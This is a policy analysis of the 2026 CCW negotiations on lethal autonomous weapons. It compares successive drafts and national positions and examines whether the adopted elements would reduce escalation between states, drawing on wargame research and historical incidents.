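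Under this part of the December text, states "should" provide interfaces that people can understand, along with instructions and training, to reduce the risk of unintended engagements. Norway reported that the adopted version includes measures to reduce risks and promote accountability, so much of this probably survived, though the phrase "unintended engagements" may not have. All three measures would help an operator understand the weapon, but none would show the other side that an attack had been a mistake.

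### The last two days

The table compares the clauses that could affect strategic risk across the three versions. "Probably kept" means that no delegation reported losing the clause and other statements suggest it survived.

| Clause | December 2025 | July 2026 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on duration, area and number of engagements | "should" | Apparently kept | Probably kept, wording uncertain |
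| No significant change of mission parameters by the system itself | "should" | Kept | Dropped on the last evening |
| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | "should" | Apparently kept | Probably kept |
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | "is prohibited" | "is prohibited" | Dropped |
| Predictability and reliability | Not named | Required | Dropped in the last two days |
| Review after significant modification | "should" | Kept | Dropped |
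| Measures against unintended engagements | "should" | Apparently kept | Probably kept, wording uncertain |

Austria said that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Norway said, more gently, that some measures had not matured in time. Both explanations can be true, since any clause still in dispute at midnight had to be removed.

Supporters of stronger rules had tried to prevent further cuts to the 3 September draft. Switzerland called that draft the "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward and said that further dilution could put the whole package in jeopardy. Brazil said more dilution would be "untenable", and Belgium said that "the only way to build from here is up". All three then joined consensus on a weaker text. A failed report would have left the Review Conference with no agreed elements at all. Human Rights Watch similarly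 judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### What the United States, Russia and Türkiye said it means

The American delegation had told the chair on 3 September that the text must state legal principles accurately and make clear when something is not a legal principle. It called this a technical exercise. The exercise was partly technical, because governments have joined different treaties, but it also determines which clauses are binding. After the adoption, the United States praised the characterization and the paragraphs on human control. It said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply, and proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on their practice, partly as "a confidence building and transparency measure".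 This proposal for later work was one of the few remarks at the preparatory meeting about how governments might reassure one another.

Russia welcomed the report and saw no convincing argument for any additional restriction. It accepted that human control is important for compliance with humanitarian law, but said states should decide for themselves what form that control takes. Under that approach, two countries could both comply even if one has an operator watch every attack and the other sets a search area and then stops monitoring the weapon.

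Türkiye gave the most detailed reading, in a statement it asked the UN to put on the record just before the final break. It said that the elements create no legal obligations and that every "must" refers to duties a state already has. It added that accepting these paragraphs did not mean accepting them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. In its reading, the references to control and human judgement set no new standard and do not require constant, direct control. Türkiye also said that nothing in the text requires a government to share source code or training data, and that the group's work should not become the basis of a binding instrument.

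Türkiye's statement does not change a text that 128 governments adopted. But its reading has support in the report, which recommended the elements "without prejudging" the nature of an instrument and without prejudice to later discussions. Türkiye could later refuse to put the same sentences into a treaty without going back on its word.

### The two additions the Red Cross wanted

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC asked for two rules that go beyond existing law. One would have banned autonomous weapons that people set off by approaching or touching them, or whose target profile represents people. The other would have restricted all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature".

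The case for the ban starts with the concern that a machine may not recognise when a soldier is wounded or surrendering, and so protected from attack. The ICRC found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon would not risk killing such people. It also warned that police forces might adopt weapons built to target people, and that armed groups or criminals might obtain them. Russia and the United States both argue that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians, and a government could also reply that soldiers make the same mistakes. But that reply requires a weapon that can tell surrender from an ambush, and the group had just removed the clauses that would have required states to show that their weapons were reliable.

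"By nature" refers to things that are always military, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how someone uses them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning but has gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes. A tank seldom changes status like that, so a machine is less likely to misjudge it. The ICRC said that earlier drafts had contained this restriction, and cited the December text, but that text refers to "military objects" without "by nature", so it could have covered the bus while the soldiers were on board.

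States adopted neither addition, as far as delegations' accounts show. The ICRC said the following week that states should settle the ban on weapons that target people in negotiations, together with a ban on unpredictable weapons. Both rules would protect civilians. The restriction to military objectives by nature would do less for relations between nuclear powers, because it would still allow attacks on missiles, warships and military radars, which are among the targets most likely to widen a war.

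### Escalation, nuclear weapons and stability

The December 2025 text does not mention escalation, nuclear weapons, nuclear command and control, or stability between states. It has no rule on warning a rival, explaining an accidental attack, or keeping autonomous forces apart in peacetime. Unintended engagements are the only risk mentioned in the text that could start a fight between two countries, and they are mentioned once.

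The adopted text also appears to contain no clause on escalation or nuclear weapons. When the chair presented it to the preparatory meeting, he listed its subjects as the characterization of autonomous weapons, humanitarian law, control and human judgement, risk reduction over a weapon's life, and accountability. More than twenty governments then described what they had gained or lost, and none mentioned a clause on escalation or nuclear weapons. Austria did refer to the effect of autonomous weapons on "peace and security", but as a reason to negotiate quickly.

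The word "security" occurs once in the December text, in the paragraph that encourages governments to tell each other how they review their weapons. There, "national security considerations" are a reason to withhold information.

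## Why do the talks deal with targeting and say so little about relations between powers?

Governments limited the CCW talks to the conduct of attacks mainly because humanitarian law was the only subject on which opponents of new rules would accept a text. The treaty's purpose, the campaign's humanitarian aims and the secrecy of military planning also contributed to this focus, but none of them prevented discussion of strategic risk. The chair's drafts contain very little about it, although Pakistan raised it in the expert group in 2023 and the UN General Assembly listed it among the dangers of autonomous weapons in its resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025.

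### The Convention's "objectives and purpose"

The 2023 mandate placed the experts' work "in the context of the objectives and purpose of the Convention", and a government could use that phrase to keep escalation off the agenda. China's *Working paper* (2025) presents the CCW as a way to deal with the humanitarian problems caused by indiscriminate use of conventional weapons. India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes a treaty that "seeks to balance military necessity with humanitarian considerations". If those are the CCW's only purposes, relations between nuclear powers belong in another forum.

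Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) takes the opposite view. It argues that the security effects of autonomous weapons are "both relevant and essential" to the experts' work because the preamble mentions détente, an end to the arms race and confidence among states. The preamble's wording supports this. But Pakistan's list of the treaty's aims also includes one that supports the other side, that limits on particular weapons "may facilitate the main talks on disarmament". The drafters in 1980 apparently expected those talks to happen elsewhere.

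The mandate also told the experts to take the existing protocols as examples. This probably narrowed the work more than the phrase did, because those protocols deal with injuries and the debris of war. They contain no model clause on warning a rival or explaining an accidental strike.

Lack of time narrowed the talks further. In January 2026 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, urged delegations not to suggest new ideas and to look for solutions that would advance the existing text, according to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. When he opened the last session on 31 August, he read out the mandate and added "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to the United Nations transcript. By then the group had its meeting room for only 30 more hours, and it was too late to introduce a subject missing from the draft.

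### The humanitarian campaign

The organisations that pressed hardest for a treaty mostly asked for rules to protect people. Stop Killer Robots told the experts in March 2026 that the central question was how to keep human decision-making from eroding, and it asked for strong rules to uphold ethical and legal standards and protect civilians (Varella, 2026, *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*). The International Committee of the Red Cross also influenced the vocabulary, as some governments adopted its working definition of an autonomous weapon (United Nations, 2024, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

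But Human Rights Watch (2024), one of the leading campaign groups, complained that the discussions so far had overlooked regional and international stability, including the risks of an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict. It wanted governments to take up these issues in the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat. The campaign's origins therefore explain why the Geneva talks put civilians first, but not why they left out stability.

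### The only ground the opponents accepted

The evidence is much stronger for the explanation that opponents of new rules would accept only humanitarian law. Varella reports that in March 2026 some delegations were still rejecting terms such as "human control" because existing humanitarian law does not contain them. The United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A year earlier, it and ten other countries, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, had submitted draft articles whose title limited them to measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law" (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2025).

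A government that opposes new obligations can accept a sentence restating the ban on indiscriminate attacks, because that ban already binds it. Humanitarian law has no rule on how close two countries' autonomous boats may come in peacetime, or how quickly a government must explain a strike it did not intend, so any clause on those subjects would be new. If these delegations objected even to "human control", which most other governments regard as necessary for obeying humanitarian law, they would hardly have accepted a clause on escalation.

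Pakistan replied in March that the experts should ask whether their safeguards could meet the challenges of the 21st century, not whether particular words had appeared in humanitarian law before. That is a better test for a new kind of weapon, and most governments wanted to keep human control. But decisions required consensus, so the opponents' test of prior use prevailed wherever they insisted on it.

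Russia resisted a wider agenda in September 2026, when some delegations suggested that the Review Conference also discuss explosive weapons in populated areas. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, Russia answered that the committee on new weapons could take up a new issue only if it already had consensus, and doubted that the subject fell within the treaty's mandate. Russia would probably also resist a proposal about stability between nuclear powers, which is further from the treaty's usual humanitarian work than the shelling of towns and closer to Russia's own military planning.

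### Military secrecy

Another explanation is that major powers do not want to discuss in front of almost 130 governments where they station forces or when they would use them. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. None of them gave this reason at the preparatory meeting. India came closest when it said that countries "inhabit different security realities" and that the talks should take account of everyone's concerns.

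China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) asks governments to respect each other's security needs and leaves each country to decide how to regulate the weapons it keeps. Russia also wants each country to choose its own forms of human control. A government that insists on deciding for itself how its operators supervise drones is unlikely to let other countries discuss where it bases them.

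But the same reluctance also weakened the rules on targeting, and those stayed on the agenda. Governments hardly tried to write a clause on force posture, and secrecy would only explain why such a clause failed. None of the titles on Reaching Critical Will's list of 2025 working papers mentions stability or escalation. The closest is a Brazilian paper on using a technical standard for ethical robotics as a building block for confidence-building measures. Titles are a rough guide to a paper's contents, but they do show what governments thought worth putting first.

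### Pakistan's case for including stability

Pakistan's 2023 paper contains the fullest argument for dealing with strategic risk in the CCW. Pakistan argued that a state that can attack without losing soldiers has less reason to hold back and may start a war it would otherwise have avoided. It also argued that the speed of autonomous weapons makes their behaviour harder to predict, which adds to the danger of miscalculation. Pakistan feared that governments with these weapons would be tempted to strike first, and that in a crisis a first attack could lead to "a spiral of reprisals".

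Another part of the argument is that a government might use autonomous weapons for anonymous killings in another country, which might then retaliate on a different front. Pakistan also expected rivals to arm themselves in response, and warned that armed groups could eventually obtain the weapons.

The paper gives no cases to support these predictions, and Pakistan has its own reasons for making them. It faces India, a nuclear-armed rival with larger conventional forces, so an asymmetry in autonomous weapons would probably hurt it. Still, that rivalry gives Pakistan a more direct reason to worry about escalation between nuclear powers than most governments at the talks had. In a 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, Pakistan warned that relying on autonomous weapons and AI advice could make the size and length of a conflict hard to control in regions with nuclear weapons.

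Pakistan wanted a binding protocol with provisions on compliance and verification. It said voluntary confidence-building measures could supplement binding rules but not replace them. The table compares the main ideas in Pakistan's 2023 paper with the chair's December 2025 text.

| Idea | In the December 2025 text? |
|---|---|
| A weapon cannot change its targeting parameters or situation of use without human approval | Partly: no "significant" change to mission parameters without human intervention |
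| A human can interrupt the weapon at every stage | Partly: timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction |
| Limits on how long and where a weapon operates | Yes, but without figures |
| A ban on weapons with effects that people cannot adequately predict, understand and explain | Partly: no use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" |
| Weapons designed to operate only where there are no civilians | No |
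| International verification | No |
| Restraint in military doctrine, and avoiding steps that drive an arms race | No |
| Confidence-building between states | Only a voluntary exchange about legal reviews |

Other governments had proposed some of the same safeguards, so the chair may not have taken them from Pakistan. States that sent their views to the UN in 2024, for instance, listed the ability to interrupt or deactivate a weapon as part of human control.

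Where Pakistan's ideas resemble the December text, it had written them as rules for a weapon or its use. It mentioned confidence-building and restraint in doctrine only in general terms, as things future work "may" include. Its proposed prohibitions and restrictions contain nothing about warning a rival, managing a crisis or keeping forces apart. Pakistan argued more fully than any other government for including stability, but it had not turned that argument into clauses the experts could negotiate.

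### China's five criteria

China's proposal comes closer to the danger of losing control than to the danger of war between states. In its 2022 paper, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and suggested a legal ban on the unacceptable kind, modelled on the protocol against blinding lasers. An unacceptable weapon has all five of these characteristics:

- it carries enough explosive or other means to kill;
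- no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The ban's scope depends on the word "all". A group of drones might be impossible to recall and change its behaviour in ways its designers did not foresee, but still usually distinguish tanks from buses. The ban would not cover it, because it does not kill regardless of target. It would also not meet China's description of an acceptable weapon, which humans must be able to suspend at any time. The paper does not explain what governments should do about weapons that fall between the two categories.

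A weapon that met all five criteria would already be illegal, because armies may not use weapons that attack without regard to who is a lawful target. The ban would therefore forbid very little that existing law allows.

According to Lawfare, an earlier Chinese position paper used the same five characteristics to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general, which would have left most weapons with autonomous functions out of the discussion. By 2022, China was using them to describe only unacceptable autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) finds that China kept this threshold through the 2025 sessions, and argues that it leaves out many of the weapons China is developing. China defends a narrow ban by arguing that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their right to use the technology peacefully.

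The December 2025 text included measures on deactivation and on changes to mission parameters, which correspond to two of China's concerns. These measures applied to autonomous weapons generally, so they covered far more weapons than China's ban. However, they were only recommendations, and the experts later dropped the one on mission parameters.

China also wrote in 2022 that military AI should help prevent the "escalation of unintended conflicts". None of the five criteria deals with escalation, and China insisted in the same paper that talks on the two categories stay within the experts' mandate.

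### The General Assembly and the Secretary-General's report

The UN General Assembly has been more willing to discuss relations between states. In a 2023 resolution, it expressed concern about the effect of autonomous weapons on "global security and regional and international stability", including the risks of an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. In 2024 it added the risks of miscalculation, escalation and the worsening of existing conflicts.

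The resolution of December 2025 still mentioned those dangers but replaced the reference to stability with "international peace and security". The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives no reason for the change. The new phrase comes from the UN Charter and is no narrower than the old one, so the change probably matters little.

More importantly, the Assembly's concerns about escalation are in the preamble. In the part that asks governments to act, the Assembly encourages them to discuss security along with legal, ethical and other questions. It then calls on CCW parties to finish their elements, and says they should address the challenges in the context of that treaty's objectives and purpose. This referred the work back to a group that wasn't writing rules about escalation.

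In 2023 the Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the subject, including its security aspects. The resulting 2024 report summarises the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations (Klare and Liang, 2024, *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*). States listed security among their concerns and asked for a comprehensive approach.

Several states wanted to exclude some air and missile defences from the definition of an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations report, they argued that these systems are defensive, follow predictable rules and have been used for decades without legal controversy. This is a reasonable argument about humanitarian law, but it is less reassuring about escalation, because a lawful defence system can still shoot down a rival's aircraft by mistake.

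Other governments kept raising strategic risk in New York. In September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister told a Security Council debate that AI without human control could destabilise the global order (Arab News, *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI*, 2025). In October Mongolia said it was particularly concerned about autonomous weapons and cyber capabilities, and supported international norms that "prevent escalation", according to a United Nations transcript. In Geneva, Japan asked in September 2026 for discussions that balanced humanitarian and security considerations, but did not say what a rule on security might contain.

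### Would a wider agenda have helped?

The argument for a narrow agenda is that every new subject gives some government another reason to object. In den Bosch made this argument in general terms, without singling out stability, when he asked delegations not to bring new ideas and told them in August that he would not ask them to "overperform on the mandate". Russia's demand for consensus before discussion and China's insistence on staying within the mandate would also have worked against any proposal on stability.

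Pakistan argued in 2023 that an agreement on humanitarian law alone would not address the danger that autonomous weapons make war more likely. It warned that if governments failed to agree on rules, they would feel obliged to defend themselves with whatever capabilities they had, and an arms race would follow. Human Rights Watch also thought the talks were neglecting serious risks, but it proposed moving them to a different forum.

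Moving to another forum also has opponents. At the preparatory meeting, India warned against parallel mandates and sets of rules, and South Korea and South Africa said that splitting the work would make it less coherent. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt had argued for doing both, with the expert group moving to negotiations while governments built support for regulation in places such as the General Assembly.

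Pakistan has also supported dividing the work between forums. In a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, it asked for a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons and for the Conference on Disarmament, a smaller negotiating body in Geneva, to take up the effect of military AI on security and stability. In October 2025 it again asked that different forums "play complementary roles within their respective mandates". This is compatible with its earlier case for including security in the CCW, but it put less pressure on the experts to write about security. The Conference on Disarmament also works by consensus, so moving the subject there would not have removed each state's veto.

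The supporters of a narrow agenda were probably right about tactics. In September, opponents of stricter rules forced out clauses on predictability and self-modification that had been discussed for years, and a new chapter on escalation would have been easier to block.

But the narrow agenda made some useful clauses harder to defend. Supporters of predictability had to answer the objection that it was not an agreed term of humanitarian law. They could also have argued that, whatever humanitarian law requires, two rival navies need predictable weapons to avoid shooting at each other by accident. Russia and the United States would have had a direct interest in that argument because their forces operate near each other.

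## Would these rules make escalation between states less likely?

Rules like the September 2026 elements would probably prevent some accidental attacks and keep others small. They would do much less to stop a crisis from growing. Most matter only once an armed conflict exists, and an attack on a warship can widen a war without breaking any of them. Agreements between navies on how to behave when they meet would deal with the problem more directly, but the November 2026 mandate leaves little room for those.

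### How autonomous weapons could cause escalation

The simplest cause of escalation is an unintended engagement. The best-known cases involved the Patriot, an American air-defence system that automatically tracks and classifies incoming objects, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to trust that classification. The next day an American F-16's instruments showed that a radar had locked on to it, and the pilot fired at the radar, which belonged to another Patriot battery. On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system again misclassified an aircraft as a missile.

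These attacks didn't lead to a crisis, because everyone involved was on the same side and had good reason to accept that they were mistakes. A rival government that lost two airmen this way would have had much less reason to believe that explanation. The cases also show that human supervision doesn't always prevent a mistake. Soldiers were supervising the battery that hit the Tornado, but they had a minute to decide and relied on what the screen showed.

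Autonomous weapons could also escalate a conflict before leaders can intervene. If an autonomous boat can return fire in two seconds and reaching the defence minister takes an hour, several ships may be sunk before anyone with the authority to stop the exchange knows about it. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists "flash wars" among the risks that analysts attribute to military AI. Captains can already defend their ships without asking a minister, but they can also hold fire if something about the attack looks odd. An autonomous boat can do that only if a programmer anticipated the oddity.

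Two opposing systems can also interact badly even when each works as designed. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used software that priced a textbook about flies based on each other's prices. One program set its price slightly below the rival's, and the other set its price about 27% above. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised both prices by more than a quarter each round, until a copy cost over $23 million.

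Something similar could happen at sea. Suppose one navy's boat follows any foreign vessel at 500 metres, and the other's switches on its targeting radar when a foreign vessel stays within 600 metres. If the first boat is programmed to treat targeting radar as a sign of attack, the two will come close to shooting whenever they meet. Neither navy is likely to discover this in testing, because each keeps its software secret from the other.

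Autonomous weapons also make it harder to tell what a rival intends. When a crewed ship fires, the other side can usually assume that an officer gave an order, but an autonomous boat may fire because of an order, a fault, an intruder in the network or a rule that someone wrote two years earlier. A government that attacked deliberately could blame the software, which makes it harder for a government that had a real accident to convince others. If the boat holds fire, the other side can't tell whether a person chose restraint or the boat failed to detect a target.

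Finally, governments may send machines on missions for which they would not risk a crew. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites studies in which American presidents, national security officials and the public were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. Drones can also be cheaper. A crewed MC-12 reconnaissance plane costs the United States $17 million, while a Predator drone that can do similar work costs just over $4 million. Some scholars argue that cheap drones make it easier to restart frozen conflicts, because a government can threaten its rival at little cost.

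### Does losing a machine provoke less than losing a crew?

One good argument that uncrewed weapons make crises safer is that nobody dies when one is lost. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, uses these cases to introduce what he calls "remote-controlled restraint".

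He gives two reasons for the restraint. A government that has lost only a drone has less need to damage its rival's forces or to defend its own reputation for toughness. Its leaders are also less angry, and anger makes people more willing to take risks for revenge. In addition, the government can keep the loss quiet more easily, because its rival has no captured pilot to show on television.

When Iran shot down an American Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that "we had nobody in the drone", although it had cost $130 million. But he also said he had approved strikes on Iran in response before calling them off, so the absence of a crew did not guarantee restraint. The United States and China resolved a drone dispute more easily in December 2016, after the crew of a Chinese navy vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The United States protested, and China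 returned the drone within a week.

Cases like these can't settle the question, because they differ in more than whether the aircraft had a crew. For instance, Turkey shot down the jet after it shot down the drone, so Russia may have been losing patience. Lin-Greenberg therefore ran what he calls comparative wargames. He gave groups of national security professionals a scenario in which a rival shoots down an American military aircraft, and each group wrote a plan for responding. He randomly assigned each group either a drone or a crewed aircraft and kept the rest of the scenario the same. He repeated the games several times with new players and checked the results with a survey experiment on military officers.

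The results supported the theory. He explained in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that deploying drones can lead to less escalation and more stable crises than deploying crewed aircraft. According to MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he argues in a later book that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning that governments have more ways to hurt each other without starting a war.

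These findings apply to only part of the problem with autonomous weapons. The drones in the games were remotely piloted, and they were the targets, whereas an autonomous boat may be the one that fires. If it kills sailors on a patrol vessel, their government has no reason to show restraint just because the attacking boat had no crew, and it may be even angrier that a machine killed them.

Total risk can also rise even if states show restraint after each loss. An earlier version of *Wargame of Drones*, first posted by Lin-Greenberg (2018), argues that drones make governments use force more often while helping to limit escalation. Suppose two navies have ten tense encounters a year with crewed ships, each with a 2% chance of leading to serious fighting. They would average 0.2 serious fights a year. If uncrewed boats halve the chance to 1% but the number of encounters rises to forty, the average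 doubles to 0.4. These numbers are invented, but judging whether drones make crises safer overall requires estimating both how often encounters happen and how likely each one is to escalate.

### What the other wargames show

The wargame most relevant to this question comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated conflict in which players commanded autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

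Players also used the autonomy settings to show resolve, changing how freely their systems could act, much as a government might put troops on alert. This is worrying because it gives commanders a reason to reduce human control when a mistake would be most dangerous. The signal also works only if the other side notices it, and a boat looks the same from outside whichever setting it is on. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals in a crisis, especially signals that a rival wants to back down.

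Some findings were more reassuring. Replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally, although crewed forces may still be better at deterring an attack. The authors called the study exploratory, which is fair. A single game can show that fast machines may cause unwanted escalation, but not how often they would, or whether people with slower weapons would have done better in the same crisis.

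More recent work has not established whether autonomous weapons make escalation more likely. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) involved many more players, 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, but it compared the experts with language models and did not test the effect of autonomous weapons. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, found "a great deal of hype" about the effects of military AI, especially among technologists, and contrasted it with more cautious work by scholars such as Edward Geist.

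Wargames have limits that adding players would not remove. Players do not risk losing an election, a ship or a child, as people in a real crisis might. The designers choose the crisis, decide what information players receive and often set the goals, and a 2026 War on the Rocks article on AI-played games suggested that the goals alone may explain much of the escalation. Most importantly for the CCW, neither Lin-Greenberg nor Wong and colleagues compared a crisis in which both sides followed rules on targeting with one in which they did not. The effect of such rules therefore has to be worked out by examining each rule.

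### Two boats at a disputed reef

Suppose two countries, Blue and Green, claim the same reef, and each patrols it with an armed autonomous boat. They are not at war. Green's boat turns sharply to avoid a fishing net, which brings it straight towards Blue's. Blue's boat classifies the turn as an attack run and fires a missile four seconds later. Green's boat sinks. Nobody was on board, but Green has a frigate eight kilometres away with a crew of 150.

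The September 2026 elements clearly cover Blue's boat, which could kill a crew, even though the vessel it sank this time was empty. It may be less clear what else they cover. If an aircraft from a country allied with Blue had supplied the radar track that led to the shot, the loose wording that Sari criticised on EJIL: Talk! would leave lawyers to decide whether the aircraft was part of the weapon. Green would more urgently need to decide whether the ally had joined the attack.

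At present, the elements legally bind neither country, except where they restate existing law. The table covers the elements that survived or probably survived the last days of the talks, and assumes they have become a protocol that both countries have accepted.

| Element | Does it apply before the shot? | Who must act | Would it have prevented the shot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Probably not, as the text links it to law applicable in armed conflict | Blue's commanders | Only if it means that a person approves each attack |
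| Limits on area, duration and number of engagements | Probably not, for the same reason | Blue's navy | Not the first shot, but perhaps the next ones |
| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Probably not, for the same reason | Blue's operators | No, four seconds is too short |
| Legal review | Yes, before Blue fields the boat | Blue's government | Probably not, as the boat can be used lawfully |
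| Testing and training | Yes | Blue's developers and navy | Perhaps, if the tests included close encounters with foreign vessels |
| Clear instructions for personnel | Yes | Blue's navy | Yes, if they forbid autonomous fire in peacetime, which no element requires |
| Investigation of incidents | Only afterwards | Blue's government | No |

Testing has the best chance of preventing the shot, but only if the tests cover how the weapon determines whether a vessel is attacking. Blue's boat met the requirement of distinction because Green's boat was a military vessel, but it misclassified Green's sharp turn as an attack. A weapon could distinguish warships from fishing boats in all of a thousand trials and still make that error, and a military lawyer who checked only for compliance with humanitarian law might never ask how the weapon interprets sharp turns.

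The duty to investigate has a similar weakness. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS calls for "internal mechanisms" to look into incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law. Blue could reasonably say that sinking an empty military boat was not such a violation, so it would have no duty under this clause to find out what happened. Even if it did investigate, it would not have to tell Green.

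Negotiators dropped a rule against a system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, but it would not have applied to Blue's boat, which followed its existing instructions. Those instructions allowed it to defend itself. Türkiye had also said, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that paragraph 36(d) would not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a human had already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". On that reading, the clause would have allowed the shot even if negotiators had kept it. A requirement that the boat's behaviour be predictable would have been more helpful, but negotiators dropped that too.

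### The crisis comes before the armed conflict

Humanitarian law does not govern how the two boats patrol, because no armed conflict exists yet. The shot might start one, since the ICRC and many lawyers hold that any use of armed force between two states is enough. But the ICRC makes an exception for mistakes, and Blue will insist this was a mistake. So if Green believes Blue's apology, humanitarian law may never apply to the incident.

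The elements share this limit, since they require human control and judgement only for compliance with law "applicable in armed conflict", as the chair put it in the United Nations transcript. A government can apply the same controls in peacetime, and it would be odd to build a boat that has them only in wartime, but the elements do not require peacetime controls.

Peacetime already has stricter rules than war. The UN Charter forbids one country to use force against another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, so Blue's boat had no right to fire at a vessel that was not attacking. But the engineer still has to turn self-defence into software. A human captain can weigh the state of relations between the two countries, the other boat's behaviour all week and the fishing net, whereas the engineer has to decide in advance which speed, distance and heading amount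 to an attack. The elements give some guidance about civilians but none about how to define an attack.

The CCW could cover peacetime conduct if governments wanted it to. Drafters can choose a new protocol's scope, and some existing protocols contain duties that apply in peacetime. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, forbids countries to transfer them to anyone. A protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore legally regulate how navies configure their boats before a war.

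### An attack can be lawful and still widen a war

Once a war has started, the elements apply in full, but they still allow many of the attacks most likely to make it worse. During the Falklands War in 1982, a British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*, killing 323 people, about half of all the Argentines who died in the war. The sinking was controversial because the ship was outside Britain's declared exclusion zone, but it was an enemy warship and most lawyers regard it as a lawful target. Argentina then rejected a Peruvian peace plan that its leaders had been considering, and two days after the sinking its aircraft hit the British destroyer *Sheffield*.

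People made that decision, and Britain's war cabinet had approved it. With autonomous weapons, a government might not make a comparable decision. A commander could send a group of underwater drones to attack enemy warships in a large area, and the drones might find a cruiser sailing away from the fighting while diplomats were close to a ceasefire. Attacking it would meet the requirements of distinction and proportionality. The commander would have exercised human control by choosing the area and the type of target, but nobody would have considered whether sinking this ship on this day was a good idea.

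The ICRC's proposal to limit autonomous weapons' targets to "military objectives by nature" would not make escalation between states less likely. It would protect civilians, but it would still allow attacks on warships such as cruisers, whose loss would do the most damage to a rival's armed forces.

Humanitarian law can't easily fill this gap, because it is designed to apply equally to both sides and doesn't cover whether an attack is wise. A rule against using autonomous weapons to attack certain warships during a small war would be an arms control rule, since it would have nothing to do with protecting civilians or preventing unnecessary suffering. Governments would want something in return for agreeing to it.

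### Could the limits lower the risk anyway?

Supporters of the elements can reasonably reply that a weapon that operates in a small area for a short time, with a cap on the number of attacks, can do less damage when something goes wrong. The rule can therefore reduce escalation without mentioning it. If ten boats may each attack twice before a person has to authorise more, a shared software fault can cause at most twenty attacks. Without a cap, the boats could continue until they ran out of missiles.

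The United States already follows a version of this approach. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons means the Pentagon can't field weapons "unbounded in time and geography", as Paul Scharre explained in a commentary for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. The directive also requires designers to consider the possible consequences of an unintended engagement and to protect systems against tampering. Because it governs what American forces may field, it applies before a war as well as during one. If the elements led other military powers to adopt similar policies, accidents between them would probably become rarer and smaller. This is the strongest argument that the CCW's work would reduce escalation.

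However, the elements set no numerical limits, and humanitarian law gives states little reason to choose strict ones at sea. It calls for tight limits where civilians are nearby, such as in a town, but allows much looser ones on open water far from shipping lanes, including some of the places where rival navies are most likely to meet.

Limits on area also work best when the two sides' areas don't overlap. Blue and Green each send a boat to the reef because both claim the water there. Both could limit their boats to a small area around the reef and comply fully, and the boats would still meet every day. To keep the boats apart, the two countries would have to compare their areas, which the elements do not require.

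Human control would make a bigger difference if it meant that a person approved every shot. Blue's operator might then have seen the net. But Italy, Russia and Türkiye read the requirement more loosely, and the soldiers in the Patriot battery show that approval can be little protection when it has to come within a minute. In peacetime, a simpler option is to set the boats so that they can't fire without an order. A navy would occasionally lose a boat that way, but if Lin-Greenberg is right, governments can take such losses quite calmly.

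### Measures between militaries

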